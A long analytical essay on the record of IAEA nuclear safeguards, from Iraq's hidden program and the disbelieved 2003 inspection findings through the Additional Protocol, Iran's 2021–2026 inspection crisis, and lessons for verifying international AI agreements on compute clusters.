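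| Raw uranium from Al Qaim was outside full safeguards | Reports on mines, ore plants and large stocks | Inspectors do not keep full accounts of raw uranium, and a state can omit a stock |
| Iraq extracted plutonium from an exempted fuel element | Reports on exempted material, with access to it | A laboratory can process a few grams between visits |
| Iraq could build plants without reporting them | Notice as soon as a state decides to build | A state that wants to hide a plant will not give notice |
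| Workshops and research without nuclear material went unreported | Reports on fuel-cycle research and listed equipment | The lists leave out bomb components and dual-use goods |
| Iraq imported equipment that no exporter reported to the IAEA | Quarterly export reports, and confirmation by the importer on request | Dual-use goods, and exporters that have not accepted the Protocol |
| Iraq could plan around inspections in April and November | Short-notice access, and visas that let inspectors return without a new application | A state can still start work just after a visit and finish quickly |
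| Iraq chose whom inspectors met | None | Inspectors have no general right to interview people |

The measures are strongest on sites that a state has declared. If the Protocol had been in force in Iraq in 1989, inspectors visiting the reactors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see Building 80 at two hours' notice. Iraq could hardly have removed its enrichment machines in that time, and swipe samples would probably have shown traces of enriched uranium even if it had. A refusal would have given the IAEA grounds to go to the Board.

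Tarmiya would have been much harder to find. One government suspected the site before the war, but it thought Iraq was building centrifuges there. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have acted on such a tip under the old rules without much stronger evidence. Under the Protocol, a tip that conflicted with Iraq's declaration could have been enough for the IAEA to request samples. Without a tip, the inspectors would have had little reason to choose Tarmiya over any other industrial site with a large electricity supply.

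Iraq would also have known the new rules. It could have kept its machines away from Tuwaitha from the start, though it would have had to build laboratories elsewhere and move its scientists to them. It also could have declined the Protocol, since governments insisted on keeping it voluntary. A former head of the IAEA's safeguards department argued, in a study for the Belfer Center and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that inspectors sometimes need more authority than the safeguards agreement and the Protocol together give them.

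## Why a correct finding was disbelieved in 2003

In November 2002, IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq after almost four years away. Under Security Council resolutions they could again enter any site without notice and ask to interview anyone in private. By March 2003 they had found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. They were right, but the United States government rejected the finding, partly on the grounds that the IAEA had missed Iraq's earlier program.

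### What the inspectors reported

Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Hans Blix as Director General, addressed the Security Council on 27 January 2003. His statement, the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, covered 139 inspections at 106 locations. He said the IAEA had "to date found no evidence" of a revived program and needed a few more months to give credible assurance that there was none. On 7 March, in an update to that statement, he raised the count to 218 inspections at 141 sites and reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revival.

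The IAEA withdrew its staff on 17 March because an invasion was coming. Its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) gives a final count of 237 inspections at about 148 locations, including more than 1,600 buildings. Newsweek's figure of 247 inspections at 147 sites, reprinted alongside Baute's article, does not match any of the agency's counts.

Inspectors now had to find out whether Iraq had anything undeclared, so they looked for what a weapons program would need. All the known uranium was under seal. Less than a third of Iraq's former centrifuge staff still worked at the company that succeeded their group. Inspectors found every critical machine tool that earlier inspectors had tagged. They also visited all the buildings that satellite images showed Iraq had put up or altered since 1998, sampled rivers and air, and drove about 8,000 km with radiation detectors.

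Inspectors also investigated Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which some governments suspected were for centrifuges. Iraq said they were for copying an 81-millimetre rocket. Governments were suspicious partly because Iraq had asked for very precise dimensions. Inspectors read the design papers and committee minutes and found that Iraqi engineers had first set the dimensions before 1987, by measuring a few imported rockets, and had changed them several times as the project struggled. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former inspector adds that they were identical to the tubes in an Italian rocket, the Medusa.

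Another accusation was that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA compared the supposed contract papers with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded that the contract papers were forgeries. It also told the Council that this did not prove Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

The IAEA was open about other gaps. Iraq had moved 32 tonnes of HMX, an explosive that can be used in nuclear weapons, and said that cement plants had used it for quarrying. Inspectors followed the paperwork but could not measure how much explosive the quarries had used. In its final report, the agency said that it had needed another two to three months to finish investigating, and that even then its assurance would have carried "a degree of uncertainty". These disclosures were much more informative than the safeguards statement for 1990.

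After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. According to the WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed to examine the intelligence failure, the group found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. David Kay, the former inspector who first led the group, said of prewar beliefs, "We were all wrong." Newsweek's Fareed Zakaria replied that the UN inspectors had been close to the truth.

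### How officials used the earlier miss

The IAEA's record became an issue before any inspector returned to Iraq. By 2002, Blix headed UNMOVIC, the UN body that had replaced UNSCOM. *Wolfowitz Had CIA* (Pincus and Lynch, 2002) reported that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, had asked the CIA to investigate Blix's performance at the IAEA. The CIA concluded that Blix had inspected Iraq's declared plants "fully within the parameters he could operate". One former official said Wolfowitz "hit the ceiling" at the conclusion, though another official denied it.

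In August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney told a veterans' convention that the return of inspectors would provide "no assurance whatsoever" and might give "false comfort". His main example, in the White House's *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention* (2002), was from 1995, when inspectors were close to declaring Iraq's chemical and missile programs fully accounted for. Then Hussein Kamel defected, and they learned how much Iraq had hidden.

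In *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council* on 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell said that inspectors had searched Iraq's main nuclear sites in 1991 and found nothing, until a defector exposed the program. *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2003), an editorial from the US government broadcaster VOA, repeated this six days later. On 7 March, according to the UN Security Council's record, Powell answered ElBaradei by saying that in 1991 the IAEA had been "just days away" from determining that Iraq had no nuclear program, and was "now reaching a similar conclusion".

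This account of 1991 was misleading. Inspectors had begun to uncover the program within two months of arriving, helped by their own photographs and samples as well as by a defector. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington research institute, found a similar distortion in the claim that inspectors discovered Iraq's biological weapons program only because of a defector. It says the inspectors found that program through "mundane detective work".

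Cheney made the argument most directly on television on 16 March, the day before the inspectors left. In the rush transcript, NBC News' *Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney* (2003), Tim Russert tells him the IAEA had said that Iraq "does not have a nuclear program". Cheney did not correct him, though ElBaradei had said only that inspectors had found no evidence of one so far. "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong," Cheney said, adding that the agency had "consistently underestimated or missed what it was Saddam Hussein was doing". He saw no reason to think its findings "any more valid this time".

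In the same answer, Cheney cited the CIA as disagreeing with ElBaradei. But he also recalled being told before the 1991 war that Iraq was eight to ten years from a bomb, when it turned out to be one or two. In August he had attributed a similar underestimate to America's top intelligence analysts. So if the IAEA deserved doubt because of its record on Iraq, those analysts did too.

Cheney could have replied that both had erred in the same direction, by missing a program. If someone tends to miss programs, their report of finding one is stronger evidence than their report of finding nothing. But this holds only if the tendency hasn't changed, and analysts embarrassed by missing a program might have become too quick to see one.

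### How much trust changes a finding

The odds formula used earlier for the clean reports of the 1980s also shows how two people can hear the same finding and reach different conclusions. Suppose a listener puts the chance that Iraq has a program at 50%, and believes that inspectors would catch 90% of such programs and never raise a false alarm. Out of 200 such countries, 100 would have a program, and inspectors would miss 10 of those programs. Those 10 countries would get clean reports, as would the 100 without a program. So 10 of the 110 countries with clean reports would have a program, and the listener's estimate should fall to about 9%.

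Another listener remembers the 1980s and thinks inspectors catch only 20% of programs. Inspectors would then miss 80 of the 100 programs, so 80 of the 180 countries with clean reports would have one, and this listener's estimate falls only to 44%. Both listeners have reasoned correctly from what they believe about inspectors.

People who were already fairly sure that Iraq had a program would end up further apart from the first listener:

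| Belief in a program before the report | After it, if inspectors catch 90% | After it, if inspectors catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 44% |
| 80% | 29% | 76% |
| 95% | 66% | 94% |

Someone who starts out 95% sure that a country has a nuclear weapons program will still think it likely after a clean report from very good inspectors. Doubts about the IAEA were therefore only one possible reason for rejecting its finding.

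A listener may also be unsure how good the inspectors are, and will then judge them by what they report. Suppose a listener is 95% sure there is a program and thinks the inspectors are equally likely to be good ones, who catch 90% of programs, or poor ones, who catch 20%. In 2,000 such cases, good inspectors would handle 1,000 and give 145 clean reports, 95 where they missed a program and 50 where there was none. Poor inspectors would handle the other 1,000 and give 810 clean reports. Only 145 of the 955 clean reports come from good inspectors, so a clean report should lower the listener's confidence that the inspectors are good from 50% to 15%, but lower belief in the program only from 95% to about 90%.

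Inspectors can lose credibility even when their findings are correct. In 2003, people already convinced that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program could take each new IAEA report of finding no evidence as further proof that the agency was missing things, as it had before 1991.

### Was the 1980s record a fair guide?

The critics had a reasonable case, based on the 1990s as well as the 1980s. Iraq had also deceived the much stronger inspections that followed the 1991 war, concealing important parts of its old program until 1995. In *Iraq*, a briefing for the US Congress, Squassoni (2003) noted that many people expected little from the new inspections because Iraq had thwarted earlier ones.

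This habit of deception may have come partly from the clean reports of the 1980s. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) suggests that in 1991 Saddam Hussein expected the new inspectors to make a few visits and then certify that Iraq had no banned weapons, much as previous IAEA teams had done. Iraq hid what it could, and its later denials became harder to believe after inspectors discovered the concealment.

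The gap in inspections from December 1998 to November 2002 was another reason for doubt. Four years is a long time in a nuclear program, and Baute pointed out how much Iraq had achieved between 1987 and 1990. The IAEA had studied satellite images during the gap, but ElBaradei told the Council that these could not replace inspections and that the agency had been unable to reach any conclusion about those years.

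Access to people was still poor. The first scientists the IAEA asked to interview alone refused to talk without an Iraqi official present. Others later came alone but insisted on taping the conversation, and only two ever agreed to talk privately without a tape. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* records that inspectors held 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested. Powell argued that a country that had decided to disarm would volunteer everything, as South Africa had, and that inspectors should not have to "look under every rock". A centrifuge plant could also fit in an ordinary building, and the IAEA had on average only 14 inspectors and other experts in its teams.

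These points justified caution, but they did not make the 1980s a good guide to 2003. In the 1980s, inspectors were confined to places Iraq had declared, and they made scheduled visits to four places at one site. The later inspectors visited 148 locations, almost all unannounced, including 27 that the IAEA had never inspected. They could take samples anywhere and read purchasing records, and they investigated sites that other governments suspected.

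The deception of 1991 to 1995 is a better comparison, because inspectors had similar rights then. But Iraq mostly kept hidden information about its old program, along with leftover documents and materials. The IAEA had largely destroyed the plants and equipment by the end of 1992, and had removed all the material that could be used in a bomb by early 1994. A working enrichment program would have been harder to hide than documents, since it would need uranium, specialised machines and skilled staff. ElBaradei told the Council in February that intrusive inspections could assess whether a country had a program even without its full cooperation, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*.

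The four-year gap was a good reason to start with a higher estimate of the chance that Iraq had a program, but a weaker reason to doubt what inspectors found once they were back. A program built during those years would still have had to be somewhere in 2003, though it might have been small, or Iraq might have dismantled it before the inspectors arrived. A fair-minded critic might therefore have put their chance of catching a program at 60%. After they found none, someone who started at 50% would have fallen to 29%, and someone who started at 80% to about 62%. The second person could reasonably have stayed worried, but should also have seen a strong case for the extra two or three months that the IAEA wanted.

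### Did intelligence analysts overcorrect?

American analysts had badly underestimated Iraq before 1991, and they may have overestimated it in 2002 to avoid repeating the mistake. The inquiries offer some support for this. Laurence Silberman, who co-chaired the WMD Commission, told reporters that the agencies had relied on old assumptions from the 1991 war, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. RFE/RL also reported that the commission called the agencies' conclusions "dead wrong" and found that they had interpreted the little evidence they had on the assumption that Saddam Hussein was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction.

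Lord Butler's 2004 British inquiry found signs that the Joint Intelligence Committee had made its estimates "on an over-cautious or worst case basis" without always saying so. The Chilcot inquiry into Britain's part in the war later quoted this in *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*. But Butler was describing assessments from 1995 to 1998, and he linked the problem more to Iraq's concealment in those years than to any mistake before 1991.

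The details fit the theory less well. If analysts were overcorrecting for a missed nuclear program, their nuclear estimates should have been the most exaggerated. The Butler inquiry found the reverse in Britain. openDemocracy quotes it as having been "impressed" by the nuclear assessments and finding those on chemical and biological weapons less complete.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that analysts were overcorrecting for 1991, since they would presumably not have waited eleven years to start. The Carnegie Endowment judged that American agencies had generally understood Iraq's nuclear program before 2002, and that their unclassified assessments were fairly reasonable until they issued a new joint estimate in October of that year. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance*, a study of how the IAEA eliminated Iraq's nuclear capability, is harsher about the earlier period. It argues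 that the IAEA succeeded in spite of American intelligence, which consistently failed to recognise what the agency had achieved.

The memory of 1991 probably made analysts more willing to accept weak evidence, but something else must explain why their judgement changed in 2002. According to Middle East Eye's *Chilcot report on intelligence failings by the UK government*, the inquiry found that the British government had never examined the hypothesis that Iraq might no longer have the weapons.

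### The decision for war and the lack of publicity

Some officials had reasons to dislike inspections regardless of the IAEA's record. Pincus and Lynch reported in April 2002 that Pentagon civilians feared inspections could delay or prevent a war. Richard Perle, a Pentagon adviser, called the inspections issue "a surrogate for a debate about whether we go after Saddam". A former official said the hawks' nightmare was that inspectors would get in, not be very vigorous and find nothing.

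Cheney's words on 16 March suggest that a better agency would not have changed the policy. He said that even if Saddam Hussein gave up everything he had, the United States would have to assume he would be "right back in business" the next day. On that view, even inspectors who caught every program would have given no reason to call off the war, because the worry was what Iraq would do later.

Governments that opposed the war had heard the same history and trusted the finding. Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, told the Security Council on 7 March that Iraq's nuclear accounts were "plausible and verifiable". He went further than ElBaradei, who was still investigating. Both sides seem to have read the IAEA's finding to suit the policy they already preferred.

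Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, thought the agency was partly to blame because its successes in the 1990s had gone "unpublicised". In 1997 and 1998, news coverage was about UNSCOM's quarrels with Iraq. By 2002 many of the officials who had followed the nuclear inspections had moved to other jobs, and alarming statements on television had more influence than the IAEA's "rather lacklustre" technical reports. Baute concluded that the agency had to make better use of the media as well as do its job.

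This helps explain why the public and many politicians were willing to believe that inspections did not work, but it explains less about the people making the decision. According to a press account of the WMD Commission's findings, reposted by the Global Policy Forum, the IAEA gave American intelligence its assessment of the aluminium tubes in July 2001, more than a year before officials began publicly citing them as evidence of a nuclear program.

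## How the reformed system has performed, 1997 to 2026

Governments designed the Additional Protocol so that the IAEA could look for undeclared nuclear material and activities, which it had hardly tried to do in Iraq before 1991. If the agency finds no sign of either, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful use. It drew this conclusion for 75 states in its latest annual report. It is hard to know how reliable these findings are, because none of the four states exposed between 2002 and 2007 had the Protocol in force when it did its secret nuclear work.

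### How the IAEA reaches the broader conclusion

The agency considers the broader conclusion only for states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) describes the procedure. Staff gather the state's accounts and declarations, the results of inspections, and relevant information from published sources and other governments, then check whether all of it is consistent. For example, if a state has declared no enrichment research, its scientists should not be publishing new results on centrifuges.

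Staff also check whether the state reported what it had to and gave inspectors the access it owed them. They must address every anomaly they find. If the agency judges that no concerns remain, it can draw the broader conclusion. This can take years. Morocco's Protocol took effect in 2011, but the IAEA first drew the conclusion for Morocco in the statement for 2024.

The agency then usually inspects the state's declared plants less often, because diverted material is less useful to a state that has no secret plant to process it. By 2023 it had reduced inspections in this way in 70 states. A mistaken broader conclusion could therefore also weaken the checks on declared material.

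The wording depends on the state's agreements and on how far the evaluation has got:

| State's position | What the IAEA found | What it concluded | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and Protocol, evaluation finished | No indication of diversion of declared material, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of "undeclared nuclear material or activities" | "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | 75 (2025) |
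| Agreement and Protocol, evaluation unfinished | No indication of diversion or of undeclared production at declared sites; evaluations of undeclared material and activities "remained ongoing" | "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | 63 (2025) |
| Agreement only | No indication of diversion or of undeclared production at declared sites | "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | 31 (2024) |

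The numbers for 2025 are from that year's Safeguards Implementation Report, as quoted in the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The number for states without a Protocol is from the IAEA's summary of its statement for 2024. At the end of 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force, so the broader conclusion covered about two in five of them.

The two conclusions differ only in the words "all" and "declared", so a hurried reader could miss the difference. The agency is much clearer in the background notes to the statement, where it writes that without the Protocol's measures it is "not able to provide credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear material". The IAEA published no such warning about Iraq in 1990. In 2023 Iraq had a Protocol in force, but the agency had not finished its evaluation and drew a conclusion only about Iraq's declared material.

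### From "no indication" to "all nuclear material"

The broader conclusion is stronger than the findings behind it. The IAEA concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" across the whole country because it noticed "no indication" to the contrary. How well that finding supports the conclusion depends on the detection probability, which the IAEA's statement does not give.

Whether a clean IAEA conclusion is well founded also depends on how likely a secret program was to begin with. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a state has one, and that the IAEA never raises a false alarm. For a clean conclusion to bring that chance below 1%, the IAEA's evaluation has to be able to catch about half of such programs. If the starting chance is 10%, it has to catch about 91%. An evaluation that is good enough for a country nobody suspects may therefore be inadequate for one that many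 governments suspect.

The evidence is better than it was for Iraq in the 1980s, when every visit had the same blind spot. Satellite images, trade reports and swipe samples have different weaknesses, so a state would have to evade all three to hide a program. Over several years, a large enrichment complex like Tarmiya would probably leave a trace in one of them, but a small centrifuge plant in an ordinary building might not, especially if the state had made the parts itself.

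In 1990 the agency considered it "reasonable to conclude" that safeguarded material was in peaceful use or adequately accounted for. Its statement now says that it "concluded" that all material was in peaceful use, which is a wider claim with less hedging. Experts may know how to read this wording, because the background notes define the conclusion as resting on the absence of indications. The evidence would support saying that the agency looked widely, found nothing, and would probably have noticed a large program.

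### Iran, Libya, South Korea and Syria

Four cases between 2002 and 2007 show who found undeclared work in practice:

| Case | Agreement in force | Who found it first | What the IAEA added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2002–2003 | Comprehensive agreement (1974) | Foreign intelligence agencies | Samples containing enriched uranium, and a history of about twenty years of concealment |
| Libya, 2003 | Comprehensive agreement (1980) | American and British intelligence | An inventory of the program, and evidence about its suppliers |
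| South Korea, 2004 | Comprehensive agreement (1975); Protocol from February 2004 | South Korea reported the work itself | Earlier samples that had raised questions, and a check of the government's account |
| Syria, 2007 | Comprehensive agreement (1992) | Israeli and American intelligence | Uranium particles from the site, and a judgement that the building was very likely a reactor |

Iran's record had been as clean as Iraq's. Hibbs (2015), in *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards*, notes that nobody had cited Iran for a breach in the 29 years since its agreement took effect. Yet in 1991 Hibbs had reported that Iranian officials secretly met Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who later turned out to be selling centrifuge technology. Several governments also told the IAEA of possible undeclared work. Iran allowed a few voluntary visits, but these confirmed nothing. A former head of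 safeguards later claimed that by early 2002 the agency's staff had suspected Iran of breaking its agreement for about five years.

In 2002 governments told the IAEA about a large centrifuge plant that Iran was building at Natanz. Mohamed ElBaradei visited the site in February 2003. Iran did not accept the 1992 rule on early notice of new plants until that month, so it could argue that its report on Natanz was not yet due, just as Iraq could have argued about Ash Sharqat.

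The IAEA was more useful once it knew where to look. Iran at first refused to let inspectors take samples at places linked to its enrichment work. After it relented, they found traces of enriched uranium at a key workshop despite alterations to the site. Iran applied the Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and inspectors used it to visit six locations in the summer of 2004 alone. Hibbs gives the Protocol some credit but thinks the most startling discoveries came from Iran's admissions that it had deceived the agency.

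Libya's program was further from success. American and British officials had been negotiating with Libya in secret since March 2003, and that October they arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted and searched. In December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programs. Inspectors then learned that it had ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges and received drawings of a bomb. Routine safeguards had revealed none of this. The evidence from Libya also helped the IAEA in Iran, because Khan's network had supplied both countries.

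South Korea is the best example of the Protocol working. In 2000, its scientists used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77%. This was far too little for a bomb, but the government should have reported it. The country's Protocol took effect in February 2004, and the government disclosed the experiments that August, around the time its first declaration was due. The IAEA already had questions about the laser research and about traces of plutonium in samples from an old research site in Seoul. The government now had to describe its research and admit inspectors to its laboratories, which gave it good reason to disclose the experiments, though a government more determined to hide them could have left them out of its declaration.

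Syria is the most worrying case. In 1981 Herbert Kouts had told American senators that a country could hide a reactor that used natural uranium and graphite, and Syria appears to have built one at Dair Alzour. Israel bombed it in September 2007, and Syria cleared the site and put up another building before inspectors arrived in June 2008. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, but Syria later refused them further access, and the agency did not judge until 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. In August 2023 the Director General told the Board that nothing new had changed this view.

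In three of the four cases, other governments' intelligence exposed the program. The negotiators of the 1971 agreement had largely expected this. The IAEA was now better at following up what it was told, but not much better at finding secret plants on its own in states that had only the older agreement.

### A perfect record with few tests

Baker (2023) gives a more encouraging account in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker examined agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests, and found that the strongest widely used system in each group had "zero known major failures". For the IAEA, that system is the comprehensive agreement together with the Protocol. Baker also found that older systems, including the comprehensive agreement alone, repeatedly missed secret plants.

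Baker acknowledges that these systems have been tested little, and counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations, all of which the systems detected. This is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that catches only half of all attempts would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three attempts if there were three.

Even less of the evidence concerns the IAEA. Baker's one example of a violation, the development of a banned missile, has nothing to do with IAEA safeguards. South Korea did its laser experiments before its Protocol took effect. The IAEA was already investigating Iran's enrichment program when Iran began applying the Protocol. Nobody has yet caught a state starting a secret weapons program while the Protocol was fully in force there.

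"Known" is also an important qualification, because the record would look the same if the system had missed a program and nobody else had found it. In 1989 the IAEA could have made the same claim about its safeguards in Iraq.

The lack of attempts may be a success, because the Protocol deters states from trying, or it may be that states planning to cheat do not accept the Protocol. If deterrence were the main reason, some governments interested in weapons would probably have accepted the Protocol and then held back. The known cases look more like avoidance. Syria and Libya had no Protocol when they did their secret work, and Iran has twice stopped applying one. But refusing the Protocol is weak evidence of a weapons program, since Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had also not brought one into force by the end of 2023.

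Baker's finding is therefore good evidence that the stronger system has not had an obvious failure like the one in Iraq, but much weaker evidence that it would catch the next government that tried to hide a weapons program.

### Iran from 2021 to the war of June 2025

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six other countries, Iran again applied the Protocol without ratifying it, but it stopped in February 2021. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, an IAEA report to its Board dated 4 June 2026, describes the consequences. Iran no longer updated its Protocol declarations, and inspectors could no longer use the Protocol to visit other sites. They also lost access to the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges. As a result, the IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

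In the same month, Iran stopped giving early notice of new plants. The IAEA regards this notice as a legal obligation, and Iran is the only country with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not provide it. In 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors, and the agency said this had seriously affected its work at the enrichment plants.

Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants. In a comprehensive assessment on 31 May 2025, the IAEA reported that Iran had never credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three other locations. It judged that these were part of an organised secret program that lasted until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* describes the assessment as clear evidence of past violations but not of a current secret program.

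On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

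By then Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The total stock amounted to about ten significant quantities. The conversion time for such material is only one to three weeks, so inspectors would normally check it often.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's Board passed another resolution demanding its cooperation. Inspectors did return to some undamaged sites. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, and Iran did not let inspectors check. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped once more.

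### What the IAEA could not verify in 2026

By the time of the June 2026 report, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. For all the other declared sites, the agency wrote that it "cannot verify the status, for safeguards purposes, of these facilities and associated nuclear material". It could not give the current size, make-up or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock, or tell whether Iran had stopped enriching.

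People often apply this finding only to the places that were bombed. *To Police Any New Nuclear Deal, IAEA Access Is Needed* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, quotes it just after naming Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, which makes it sound narrower than it is. The finding is an admission of ignorance about 19 declared nuclear facilities and one smaller location, and ten of those facilities were not hit in the attacks of June 2025. In 1990 a British minister had done the opposite, making a narrow finding about Iraq sound broader than it was.

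One of the unverified facilities is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. The IAEA cancelled its first inspection when the war began and has never seen the plant, so it knows little more about it than it would about a secret one. According to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026), the agency still did not know in November exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

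Diplomacy had not restored access by November. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but Iran's foreign ministry denied having agreed to them. Inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed facilities by 13 November (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

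Earlier in November Iran had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), though it promised to resume safeguards once conditions allowed. Iran has a real difficulty, because inspectors would have to find out where the enriched uranium is, and Iran presumably fears that this information would reach the governments that bombed it. But the danger does not explain why Iran kept inspectors out of centrifuge workshops for four years before the first attack.

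### Iran's charge of partiality

After the strikes of June 2025, Iran accused Grossi of partiality (Alvira, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, 2026). Iranian officials argued that the May assessment had given Israel a pretext. In November 2026 Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said that holding Iran responsible for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

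Grossi answered in interviews during the June 2025 war that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb and that the decision to attack was political. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman replied that this came too late. Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the attacks that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and had recalled resolutions calling such attacks a violation of international law. The Board commended the agency's "professional, independent and impartial efforts" in its resolution of 12 June 2025.

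The Board's praise is weak evidence because it appears in the same resolution that found Iran in non-compliance. The assessment itself is a better defence, because it reported serious past violations without claiming to have found a current secret program. People who wanted a case for war could quote the violations, just as both sides in 2003 read the agency's findings on Iraq to suit their own policies.

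Critics of Iran have complained too. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, objected that the June 2026 report contained less about the location of the enriched uranium than Grossi had told journalists. This criticism is fair, because an agency that wants governments to rely on its formal reports should not save useful details for interviews.

### Reporting that no conclusion is possible

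In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. According to the European Union, the agency then drew no safeguards conclusion for 2025 about the material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. The IAEA has also reported that it can draw no conclusion about North Korea, where it does not carry out safeguards.

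This is a big improvement on 1990, when the annual report did not disclose that inspectors saw little more than a quarter of Tuwaitha. The June 2026 report shows what inspectors have not seen in Iran and how long they have been kept away, so governments can decide for themselves how much the missing information matters.

The agency can withhold a conclusion without accusing a country of wrongdoing. In Ukraine, Russia's invasion has kept inspectors from some of the declared material, so the agency again could not draw the broader conclusion for 2025. It still reached a conclusion on declared material and reported no indications of a proliferation concern. In Iran, which unlike Ukraine has not cooperated, the agency also distinguished what it could not check from what it suspected.

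The IAEA has been slower to withhold conclusions about states that nobody suspected. Since the 1970s, states with little or no nuclear material have been able to sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most safeguards procedures. The original version suspended even the requirement to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to inspect. The IAEA's Board recognised this as a weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter text, but existing protocols stayed in force until each state agreed to change its own. The agency went on reporting no indication of diversion in states with the original version, although it had no right to inspect them. It stopped drawing conclusions for these states only in its statement for 2024, when 15 of them were left.

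## What an inspector of AI programs could miss, as seen in 2023 to 2026

No international body inspects AI programs the way the IAEA inspects nuclear programs. Researchers have proposed how such a body might work, and some AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators.

A state might accept inspection to reassure a rival. If two governments each fear that very capable AI would give the other a decisive military advantage, both might be willing to stop at an agreed limit, but not alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to hold back if they cannot trust others to do the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI able to undermine strategic deterrence could give states a reason to strike first. If a neutral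 body could show that both sides were keeping to the limit, both would have less reason to race or attack.

Both failures over Iraq could recur with AI. If inspectors missed a secret AI program, the state that kept its word would fall behind. If they correctly found no program but a rival disbelieved them, as the United States did in 2003, that rival might race or attack anyway.

### Correctness and completeness in AI

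Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, propose that organisations declare the large computing clusters they own and what they use them for. "Large" means thousands of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, working for several months. Inspectors would check that these declarations were correct and complete, which involves four questions:

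| Question for inspectors | Possible violation | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chips do the work that the state declared? | A false account of how a developer trained a model | North Korea understating how often it had separated plutonium |
| Did the declared work follow the rules? | Openly using a model that lacks a required approval | Enriching above an agreed limit at a declared plant |
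| Did declared chips also do undeclared work? | A secret training run at a known data centre | Iraq irradiating secret fuel in an inspected reactor |
| Are there undeclared chips? | A hidden data centre | Tarmiya |

A state that wants to cheat needs only one way to do it, so Baker and colleagues estimate that a system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly its chance on whichever of these questions it answers worst. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared data centres but only 20% at hidden ones. A well-informed cheat would build a hidden data centre, so the system would catch about 20% of planned violations. Better checks at the declared sites would not raise that figure. The estimate assumes that the cheat can afford the hidden route, which may cost much more.

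### Checking a declared data centre

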